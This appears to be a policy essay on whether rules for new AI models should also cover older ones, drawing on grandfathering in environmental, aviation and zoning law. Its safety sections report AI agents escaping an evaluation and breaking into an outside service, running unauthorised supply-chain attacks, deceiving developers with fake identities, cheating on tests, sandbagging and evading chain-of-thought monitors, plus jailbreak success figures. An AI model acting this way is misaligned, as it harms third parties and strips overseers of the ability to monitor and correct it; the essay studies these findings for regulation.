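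The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recently set three OpenAI models against a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The models had to take control of the research department's systems without login details or a deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. OpenAI released Sol in July 2026, only two months before GPT-6 Astra.

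According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was responding to the attack, and a setup error let the models start further inside the network than planned. These conditions favoured the attacker, which matters more for judging the danger to a real company than for comparing models. The newest model was also the cheapest to use, at a median of $168 per successful run compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and cheaper attacks could mean more attempts.

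Other tests show smaller gaps. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports success rates of 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 27 percent for Sol on long cyber scenarios. On shorter tasks in evading detection, the rates were 52 and 51 percent.

OpenAI's own ratings also rose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated Sol's cyber capability High, while GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model to reach the next level, Critical. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

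### How well safeguards resist misuse

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes tests of two leading systems released six months apart. The tests looked for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. An expert took 10 minutes to defeat the first system's protections against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Defeating the second system's protections took more than 7 hours and required a new attack.

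That is a large improvement, but biological misuse is one of the areas developers defend most heavily, and in every system it tested, AISI still found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request. More capable models are also not automatically better protected. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort developers put into defence.

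Developers report progress in their own tests. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, though it also refused more legitimate ones. But OpenAI saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in its next Astra model and then adjusted the refusal rules for high-risk requests, according to a company statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

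Independent researchers have found both improvements and setbacks:

- *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for a care robot. Later models generally committed fewer violations. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61, where −1 would mean that every newer model did better than every older one.
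- *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases from four families. Attacks succeeded 8 percent more often against the newer GPT models and 10 percent more often against the newer Claude models, but less often against newer Pixtral and Qwen models. The GPT increase came from prompts with images; text-only attacks became slightly less successful.
- *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) ran the same automated attacks on four generations of Google's open Gemma models. The third generation did worse than the second, and the fourth did best.

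The care-robot study is the broadest, but its correlation partly reflects very old models, such as a version of GPT-3.5 that performed unusually badly. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence about whether this year's model is safer than last year's.

Accidental harm can also grow as a model becomes more useful. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found that in every family it studied, the newest models more often wrote code that both worked and was secure. In some cases, though, security improved less than the ability to write working code. Suppose an old model writes 40 working programs out of 100, of which 30 are secure, and a new one writes 80, of which 52 are secure. The new model writes more programs that are secure, but it also writes 28 working programs with security holes, up from 10.

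### How models behave without misuse

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning that it more reliably does what its users and developers intend. In a simulation based on the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol over 54,218 tasks, though Astra received more flags for searching for passwords and other credentials. If customers gave Astra more than about 2.1 times as many tasks as Sol, it would produce more serious flags in total.

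OpenAI also built a test based on a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped an internal cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. Sol exceeded its authority in 48.2 percent of cases and Astra in none, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

AISI found the opposite in its own simulation, where newer models attacked more often. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unauthorised attack on outside software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older Sol and none for the still older GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, but it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval.

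Both results can be right. A developer can train a model not to repeat a known failure, which may explain why Astra did so well on OpenAI's test. AISI counted completed attacks, so a more capable model would score worse even if it were no more inclined to attack. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block this activity, and it warned that Astra had noticed signs of a simulation, which might have changed its behavior.

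Broader comparisons show no steady trend. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The main measure of violations fell in five families and rose in four, and several of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. The Grok and GPT families worsened most clearly. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes broke the rules of its cyber tests, with no clear relationship between cheating and capability.

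Some narrower problems have improved. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3.0 models scored lower than the 2.5 models for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 about as well behaved overall as Opus 4.5, but found increases in some kinds of misbehaviour. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic described the risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview" (quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*). Mythos Preview was a more capable model from earlier in 2026.

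The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample to the idea that the latest model is always the safest. The model had trouble staying within scope, and OpenAI was also dissatisfied with the model's reports to users about the work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This doesn't establish that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than the models already on sale, but a delay that keeps customers on an older model can be the safer choice.

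### Newer models are harder to check

Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working. OpenAI reports that the chain of thought became less informative between Sol and GPT-6 Astra. When researchers told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test, monitors failed to detect it, and Astra could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. Its score for controlling what appears in its chain of thought rose from 16.1 percent to 60.9 percent, according to Forkast.

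OpenAI stresses that it told the model to evade monitoring in these tests. But Transformer quotes OpenAI admitting that it would probably miss covert underperformance too. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated.

This weakens the behavioural comparisons. If newer models recognise tests more often and behave better when they do, the same test will understate their misbehaviour more than that of older models. The same low misbehaviour score is then more trustworthy for an older model than for a newer one.

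### When better safeguards outweigh greater capability

Two parts of the misuse formula can move the result in opposite directions. The table below uses OpenAI's refusal rates and Irregular's success rates on long scenarios. The tests used different tasks, so the results are only an illustration.

| Model and number of tries at a jailbreak | Chance of getting past the safeguards | Chance that the model then succeeds | Overall chance |
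|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one try | 41% | 27% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one try | 8.5% | 59% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ten tries | 99.5% | 27% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ten tries | 59% | 59% | 35% |

Someone is more likely to succeed with the older model on a single try, but with the newer one over ten tries. The calculation assumes that each try is independent and that OpenAI doesn't ban the account. Quick bans therefore matter more for a capable model. No number of tries with the older model will succeed at an attack that only the newer model can carry out, such as the one on Zero Energy.

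### How an unchanged model's risk changes

The software around an old model improves even though the model's weights stay the same. AISI raised a leading model's score on its cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points by giving it better instructions and tools. The improved setup could match an ordinary setup's 25 percent success rate with about 13 percent as much compute. A safety assessment done at a model's release can therefore underestimate what people can do with it two years later.

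Attack methods also spread. An expert may need hours to find a jailbreak, but once it is public, a novice can copy it in minutes. In the Gemma study, attacks rarely carried over from one generation to another, so a new attack on the latest model won't necessarily work on an old one. But each old model's known weaknesses accumulate over time. OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing, and it can add filters to any model it still serves. Nobody can patch open-weight copies that people have already downloaded, and users can remove their safeguards cheaply.

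An old model also matters less when defences improve. After the Zero Energy test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to disconnect old systems that they can't patch or monitor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. If they do, a model that can exploit only familiar flaws will have fewer targets.

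Attackers also gain alternatives as a model ages. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Once an equally capable open model is available, tighter rules for an old commercial model prevent less misuse, because attackers can switch to the open one. The old model may also have few users left, as GPT-4o did in its last weeks in ChatGPT.

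### What a rule for new models covers

Whether a rule limited to new models misses much depends on whether an old model could do the same harm.

| | Misuse within the old model's ability | Misuse beyond the old model's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | The rule leaves a gap, because the old model may have weaker safeguards and remains exempt | Little danger at first, though better tools may bring some of these tasks within reach |
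| New model | The rule applies, but a misuser may be able to switch to the old model | The rule covers the greater risk, and the old model is no substitute |

Irregular's simpler network attacks belong in the left-hand column because Sol succeeded at 94 percent of them and Astra at all of them. Strict safeguards on Astra would do little to stop such attacks if Sol were easier to jailbreak and still available. Zero Energy belongs in the right-hand column.

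The right-hand column is the best argument for aiming rules at new models, and it differs from the case of coal. Old power stations could generate the same electricity as new ones, so strict rules for new stations kept dirtier ones in use. But Sol lacks Astra's abilities, so exempting Sol does not help an attacker who needs them. Delaying a more capable model also gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers can use it, a period that AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". In the left-hand column, the same delay is harmful if the new model has better safeguards, because people spend longer using models with weaker ones.

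This argument justifies stricter duties for more capable models, which are not always the newest. A small model released this year may be less capable than last year's largest one, so a rule based only on release date could put the stricter duties on the less capable model. The argument also does not justify exempting old models from duties that would be easy to meet, such as reporting incidents or blocking known jailbreaks.

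## Ways to end an exemption

A government that wants old AI models to meet some of the duties that apply to new ones can borrow tools that other regulators have used for decades. The Clean Air Act relied mainly on a trigger, an action by the owner that ends the exemption, so the owner controlled the timing. Bruce Huber's *Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (2011) compares triggers with timetables. (Peter Huber, who described the old-new division, is a different author.) A trigger can settle a fight in the legislature because owners keep some control, but it also gives them a reason to avoid ever setting it off and to argue about what does. A fixed date leaves less to argue about, so companies push for a late one.

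### Sunset clauses

The American phase-out of loud airliners worked roughly as planned. In 1977 the FAA adopted a stricter noise standard, Stage 3, for new designs, while airlines kept flying older Stage 2 aircraft. The Airport Noise and Capacity Act of 1990 gave airlines until December 31, 1999 to stop using Stage 2 jets heavier than 75,000 pounds. FAA rules also required each airline to cut its Stage 2 fleet by 25 percent by the end of 1994, 50 percent by the end of 1996 and 75 percent by the end of 1998, or else bring quieter aircraft up to a set share of its fleet by the same dates. These interim deadlines made it hard for an airline to put off the change and then claim that it couldn't meet the final deadline.

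The deadline held, but it did not retire every old aircraft. Many owners fitted hush kits, which quieten an engine enough to meet the noise limit, and Delta flew its last DC-9s until January 2014. The law allowed this because it limited noise, not age. The weight limit left a larger gap, since lighter jets kept their exemption until the end of 2015, when a law that Congress passed in 2012 ended it.

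The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill, required new tankers to have double hulls and phased out existing single-hull tankers on dates that depended on their age and size. The maximum age for the largest single-hull tankers fell from 28 years in 1995 to 23 in 2000, and their general phase-out ended in 2010. Ships with a double bottom or double sides had until 2015. Staggered dates spread the work across shipyards and removed the oldest ships first.

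A national deadline can also push old equipment into other countries. The *Prestige*, a 26-year-old single-hull tanker, was over the American age limit but was still allowed to carry oil elsewhere when it broke up off Spain in November 2002.

The European Union limited how long exempt plants could run. Under a 2001 directive on large combustion plants, the owner of an old power station could opt out of new emission limits by promising to run it for no more than 20,000 hours between the start of 2008 and the end of 2015, an average of 2,500 hours a year, or a little under 29 percent of the time. Owners could save the hours for cold evenings when power was scarce and prices were high. In Britain, Kingsnorth closed in December 2012 and Didcot A in March 2013, well before the final date. The weakness of an hours allowance is that it does not limit how much a plant pollutes in each hour, and an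 owner with a few thousand hours left has little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment. A later directive offered a second allowance of 17,500 hours but excluded plants that had taken the first, so their owners could not use it to extend the exemption.

Deadlines fail when governments don't enforce them or keep moving them. American owners of underground fuel tanks had until December 22, 1998 to upgrade or close them, and faced fines of up to $11,000 a day for operating a tank that didn't comply. Bruce Huber cites a federal audit office's 2001 estimate that over a quarter of tanks still didn't meet the rules. Congress also moved the second deadline for industrial discharges under the Clean Water Act from 1983 to 1989. Each extension makes the next deadline less believable, and companies that complied on time get nothing for the money they spent.

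Congress never set an end date for coal plants' exemption. A 1998 bill by Senator Patrick Leahy would have given existing generating units ten years to meet New Source Review standards. Varadarajan notes that this bill and a similar one by Senator Joseph Lieberman failed.

### Retrofit duties

A retrofit duty lets the old unit stay in use but requires its owner to fix it. For example, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design. Nobody may fly an affected aircraft that does not comply with the directive.

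This can be slow, as it was with the rudder of the Boeing 737. A 737 crashed near Colorado Springs in 1991, killing 25 people, and another near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132. Investigators eventually traced both crashes to the rudder controls. In 2002 the FAA ordered airlines to install a redesigned system within six years, so some aircraft could fly with the old one until 2008, 17 years after the first crash. A directive also covers only the defect that investigators have found, and the rest of the aircraft keeps its old certification basis.

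A French reactor's licence has no expiry date, but the operator must review the whole plant every ten years, whether or not anyone has found a defect. The operator checks whether the plant still meets its own requirements, then assesses how close it can come to meeting those for newer reactors. In February 2021 the French regulator set the conditions for the country's 32 oldest operating reactors to run beyond 40 years. The conditions included equipment to stop a molten core from burning through the concrete base, a feature of new reactors.

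Under the American cost test, the regulator must justify each improvement, whereas in France the operator must present a list of improvements every ten years. The French approach requires a great deal of engineering work from one company, EDF, and the regulator let it complete some of the changes several years after each review. A danger that appears soon after a review also needs a faster procedure.

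### Reopeners

A reopener is useful when nobody can tell in advance what the better standard will be. Under the EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, experts from governments, industry and environmental groups periodically agree on the best available techniques for an industry. Once the European Commission publishes their conclusions, national authorities have four years to reconsider the permits of existing plants in that industry, including plants whose owners have changed nothing, and make sure that the plants comply.

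For large power stations, the Commission published conclusions in August 2017, so permits had to reflect them by August 2021. Poland sued, and in January 2021 an EU court annulled the decision because the Commission had used the wrong voting rules. The annulment could have undone four years of preparation, but the court kept the standards in force until the Commission adopted them again that November.

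The previous reference document for these plants dated from 2006, so a reopener can be slow even when it works. Authorities can also grant weaker limits if a plant's location or technical features would make compliance disproportionately expensive.

A badly designed reopener can prolong an exemption. American hazardous-waste sites could operate under relaxed rules until the EPA decided on their permit applications. Bruce Huber writes that the relaxed rules lasted for years because thousands of applications were waiting. By contrast, the Clinton administration promised some landowners that it would not reopen their endangered-species agreements for 30, 50 or 100 years.

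### Charging old and new units alike

The fourth tool lets the owner keep an old unit but makes doing so more expensive. The American market in sulphur dioxide permits began with the largest coal plants in 1995 and covered nearly all coal plants from 2000. Sulphur dioxide emissions from American power stations fell from about 15.7 million tons in 1990 to a little over 5 million in 2010, though later regulations and cheaper low-sulphur coal also contributed.

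A price on emissions reverses the new source bias. In the earlier worked example, a rule that applied only to new units delayed replacement from year 20 to year 28. A charge of 2 for each unit of emissions would cost the old unit 20 a year and an uncontrolled new one 8, so the owner would replace the old unit in year 14. Above a charge of about 5.3, the owner would also save money by installing the controls, which cost 16 a year and cut a new unit's emissions from 4 to 1.

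Most old power stations received their sulphur permits free, in proportion to their past fuel use, while new ones generally had to buy theirs. This gave old plants another exemption in financial terms, but it need not delay their replacement. An owner who uses a free permit gives up the chance to sell it, and owners who closed a plant kept its allocation. If closing had forfeited the permits, the owner in the example would have waited until year 24.

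Governments and companies can also pay owners to give up old equipment. In 1990 the oil company Unocal bought more than 8,000 pre-1971 cars in the Los Angeles area for $700 each and scrapped them. In the scrapping formula, the payment raises the car's scrap value, so fewer repairs are worth paying for. But owners are most eager to sell cars they would soon have scrapped anyway. If 40% of the sellers would have scrapped their cars that year without the payment, Unocal paid about $1,170 for each car it removed early.

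In the summer of 2009, the federal "cash for clunkers" programme spent nearly $3 billion on trade-in credits of $3,500 or $4,500 each and took almost 700,000 cars off the road. Many of the buyers would have bought a car within months anyway. Scrapping payments are politically easy because owners volunteer, but they reward people for having kept equipment the government wants removed.

### Whether owners are owed an exemption

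All of these tools take something from people who invested under older rules. The best-known case for doing so without relief is *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* by the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1986), which treats a change in the law as a business risk, like a fall in demand. Governments don't normally compensate companies for such risks, because a company that bears them has a reason to prepare.

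Owners who expect an exemption have less reason to prepare for future rules. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a future rule will require a power plant to undergo a $100 million retrofit. By spending $10 million now on extra space, the owner could cut the later cost to $40 million, an expected saving of $18 million. An owner who expects no relief will spend the money, but one who expects an exemption will not. The plant will then be expensive to retrofit, and the owner can cite that expense as a reason to exempt it. Kaplow (1992), in *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, extends the objection to phase-ins and compensation, since they shield investors in the same way.

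He also thinks that arguments from reliance are circular. People rely on the protection they expect from the law, so their reliance can't settle how much protection the law should give. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, adds that legal changes produce windfalls as well as losses. Under grandfathering, the owner of an exempt plant gains when new competitors face higher costs, and hardly anyone proposes to tax that gain.

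This later work is more cautious than the first article and offers a framework rather than recommending one rule for every transition. According to Adler's summary in *Legal Transitions*, the original argument applies where the new rule is itself desirable. If legislatures often adopt bad rules, exemptions limit the damage. The argument also relies on private insurance markets to spread the risk, so it is weaker where those markets work badly.

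*On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell 2007) makes the best economic argument for keeping an exemption, which is that some owners have already spent heavily to comply with the old rule. If a factory installed a $20 million filter five years ago, replacing it with a slightly better one may cost far more than the extra benefit is worth, even though a new factory should buy the better one.

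Retrofit costs can justify relief, but owners are partly responsible for them. A sensible policy might therefore exempt equipment that owners bought in good faith to meet the last standard, while refusing to promise the same exemption next time. Lawmakers should also set the rules for new and old units together, because a slightly milder standard for new units, combined with less relief for old ones, can do more good than a very strict standard that deters owners from building new units.

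Even a limited exemption can grow, because owners who profit from it can lobby to extend it. Nash and Revesz (2007) conclude in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* that neither incentives nor fairness supports an exemption without significant limits.

American zoning law has a well-tested way to end exemptions, called amortisation. A city bans a use of land but lets existing owners continue for long enough to recover a reasonable part of their investment. Serkin and Vandenbergh (2018), in *Prospective Grandfathering*, report periods of one year for adult businesses in Spokane and eight in Charlotte. Most courts have accepted the practice, though some, including Missouri's, have rejected it. Waiting for exempt uses to end on their own tends to fail because the ban can protect them from competition, as when it gives a neighbourhood's only shop a small monopoly.

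The date a grace period ends depends on when it starts. Varadarajan proposed giving old coal plants a date by which they must install modern controls or close. A typical period for a large structure is 40 years, which would end in 2005 if counted from a plant's opening in 1965, but in 2043 if counted from a new law in 2003. Varadarajan favours counting from the plant's opening, because owners had already had three decades of lenient treatment. A California court reasoned similarly about San Diego's billboards, adding three years under earlier ordinances to a 90-day grace period. But it also held that the city had to pay compensation for removing many signs near federal highways, because Congress had already required this in response to lobbying.

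Serkin and Vandenbergh propose a "sunrise" rule, in which a government announces today, before new plants are built, that strict limits on gas-fired power will begin around 2050. Investors can still build, but they have to earn their money back before then. At 6 percent interest, a $1 billion loss 30 years from now is equivalent to losing about $170 million today, so investors have less reason to oppose the rule now, and it is harder to attack as a confiscation of property. The approach depends on later governments keeping the date.

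AI developers have a weak claim to long relief under any of these theories. They earn what they can from most commercial models within a few years, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States began debating rules for such models before many of the current ones existed. Business customers differ because they did not choose the model's safeguards and may need months to switch to another model.

### Europe's AI dates as sunset clauses

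The EU's exemption for older general-purpose models has a sunset clause that ends it on 2 August 2027. Providers will have retired most hosted models by then, so the deadline will mainly affect long-lived models and those with released weights.

The exemption for high-risk systems intended for public authorities ends on 2 August 2030. For listed uses, the last systems to qualify for the exemption get 32 months from the start of the rules, which is a reasonable period for an office that has to run a tender and train its staff. The July 2026 amendment postponed the start of the high-risk rules but kept the 2030 date, which is a good sign that the date will hold. A private employer's hiring system has no final date, even though it may do the same job as a public one.

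Europe has set an end date for the exemption of models that are replaced quickly, but not for many products that may be replaced more slowly. Requiring private systems to comply by 2030, as public-sector systems must, would close the gap. Companies would object that they designed their products before the technical standards existed, but suppliers to the public sector must overcome the same problem.

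A limit on use, like the 20,000 hours, could help customers leave an old model gradually. The developer might serve the model only to existing customers, up to a fixed total number of requests. Such a limit suits harms that accumulate with use, such as insecure code. It does little to stop someone from using the model to build a weapon or launch a major cyberattack, because a handful of requests might be enough.

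### What developers can retrofit

Hosted AI models are far easier to retrofit than boilers or aircraft, because every request passes through the developer's computers. Models whose weights have been released are harder to retrofit than boilers or aircraft.

| Measure | Hosted model | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer can add them for every customer | Hosting companies can add them, but people running their own copies can leave them out |
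| Further training | The developer can replace the weights everywhere | The developer can publish a safer version, but the old copies remain |
| Access limits, such as identity checks and bans | The developer can impose them at once | Only hosting companies can impose them |
| Withdrawal | The developer can stop serving the model | The developer can take down its download page, but not other people's copies |

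For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a scrubber is a filter. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that, in tests, adding filters to an existing Claude model cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The filters increased computation by about 24 percent and made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests. Later versions need less computation. A developer can also use much the same filter for several models, so an old model with four months left may still be worth protecting.

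Further training changes the model itself, so it can break customers' software or introduce new faults. A filter is easier to undo. Neither will stop every misuse, and a filter that checks each request separately may miss an attacker who splits a task into innocent-looking pieces.

A retrofit duty needs a legal safeguard, because a safety fix could end a European product's exemption if it counted as a significant design change. Lawmakers could specify that changes made solely to reduce a risk don't end the exemption, but they would have to stop companies from describing every upgrade as a safety fix.

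### A reopener for AI

The AI Act already contains something close to a reopener for the most powerful general-purpose models. A panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a possible systemic risk. The Commission can evaluate the model and, if it finds serious grounds for concern, require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model or order its withdrawal or recall. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026, but it is less clear how far it could use them before August 2027 on a model still in its grace period.

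A fuller reopener would specify in advance the evidence that would trigger it, such as a serious incident that investigators trace to the model, or a test showing that the model, with today's tools, can do something its release assessment ruled out. A published jailbreak would count if it defeated the safeguards in an area such as biological weapons. The model's age alone would not be enough, since many old models are harmless.

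A regulator should need stronger evidence to order a more costly remedy. Suppose a model would do $50 million of harm a month if a warning about it is right. A filter that costs $200,000 a month is worth adding if the warning has more than a 0.4 percent chance of being right. Withdrawing the model, at a cost to customers of $10 million a month, requires a chance above 20 percent. A regulator could therefore order a filter on a credible report and wait for its own tests before ordering withdrawal.

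The developer should not make the final decision, because it loses revenue if the model is withdrawn. Masur and Nash (2010), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, argue that an independent agency is often the best body to decide on transition relief. The same reasoning favours an independent agency here, if its staff can test models. The agency would need to hear from the developer, since a rival could submit weak evidence to get the developer's model restricted.

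A developer might have three days to add a temporary filter or access limit in an urgent case, 30 days to propose a lasting fix and 90 days to complete it. These periods are only a starting point, and the rule for what happens if the agency misses its own deadline matters more. The hazardous-waste backlog suggests that temporary limits should stay in force until the agency decides, with a quick appeal for the developer so that the agency can't restrict a model indefinitely by failing to act.

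Protection for customers who depend on the model should vary with the risk. If the risk is moderate, they could keep their usual notice period. If it is severe, the developer could close public access and let vetted customers continue for a limited time under closer monitoring. A hospital that needs the old version for a validated task might qualify. Kaplow's reasoning applies to customers too, since those who know that a model may be withdrawn at short notice will test a substitute in advance. The law and their contracts should therefore both warn them.

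### Released weights and the impossibility of recall

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut down the models it covered. Supporters of open models objected that developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers, so the requirement might amount to a ban on releasing weights. Legislators then narrowed the requirement to models and derivatives under the developer's control.

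That argument was fair against a duty no one could perform, but it goes too far if it is used to exempt released models from every duty. A developer can still document an old model, report incidents, warn users about a fault and publish a safer version. The EU excuses providers of free and open-source models from some documentation, unless the models pose a systemic risk, but the providers must still publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy.

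A complete exemption would also reward developers for releasing model weights, which they can't undo. A company that expected a new rule could release its weights beforehand and escape the rule permanently, while a competitor that kept its model on its own servers would have to comply. Because tools applied after release work so poorly, a strict check is most useful before release.

A rule could also reduce use of an open model without recalling it. Large models need expensive chips, so many people rent access to an open model from a cloud company. The rule could require any company that serves the model to the public at scale to add filters, whoever trained it. This would miss determined attackers with their own hardware and burden some legitimate hosts, but it would still reach ordinary users.

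In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended against immediate restrictions on open weights. It wanted the government to collect evidence on their risks, compare it with set thresholds and act if necessary. This is a reopener for policy on future releases, but it can't undo past ones.

### Prices and liability for old models

Sulphur trading worked partly because chimney monitors could measure each ton emitted. Nobody can measure a model's expected harm that way. A charge on training compute would fall mainly on new models, and a charge on all computation would tax a harmless translation as heavily as a dangerous request. Buyouts are less effective for open-weight models, because someone paid to delete a copy can download another.

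Liability comes closer to charging developers equally for old and new models. If a developer pays for the damage its models cause, an old model with poor safeguards becomes more expensive to keep in service, and the developer can decide whether to fix or retire it. Bruce Huber finds that American environmental laws on liability and disclosure usually treat old and new alike. The Oil Pollution Act gave existing tankers years to meet the double-hull rule but raised their liability for spills at once.

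Europe has not followed that pattern for software. Its new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software and AI systems, applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under rules from 1985. Even a liability rule that treated old and new products equally would have limits, since victims may be unable to show which model an attacker used, and a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns.
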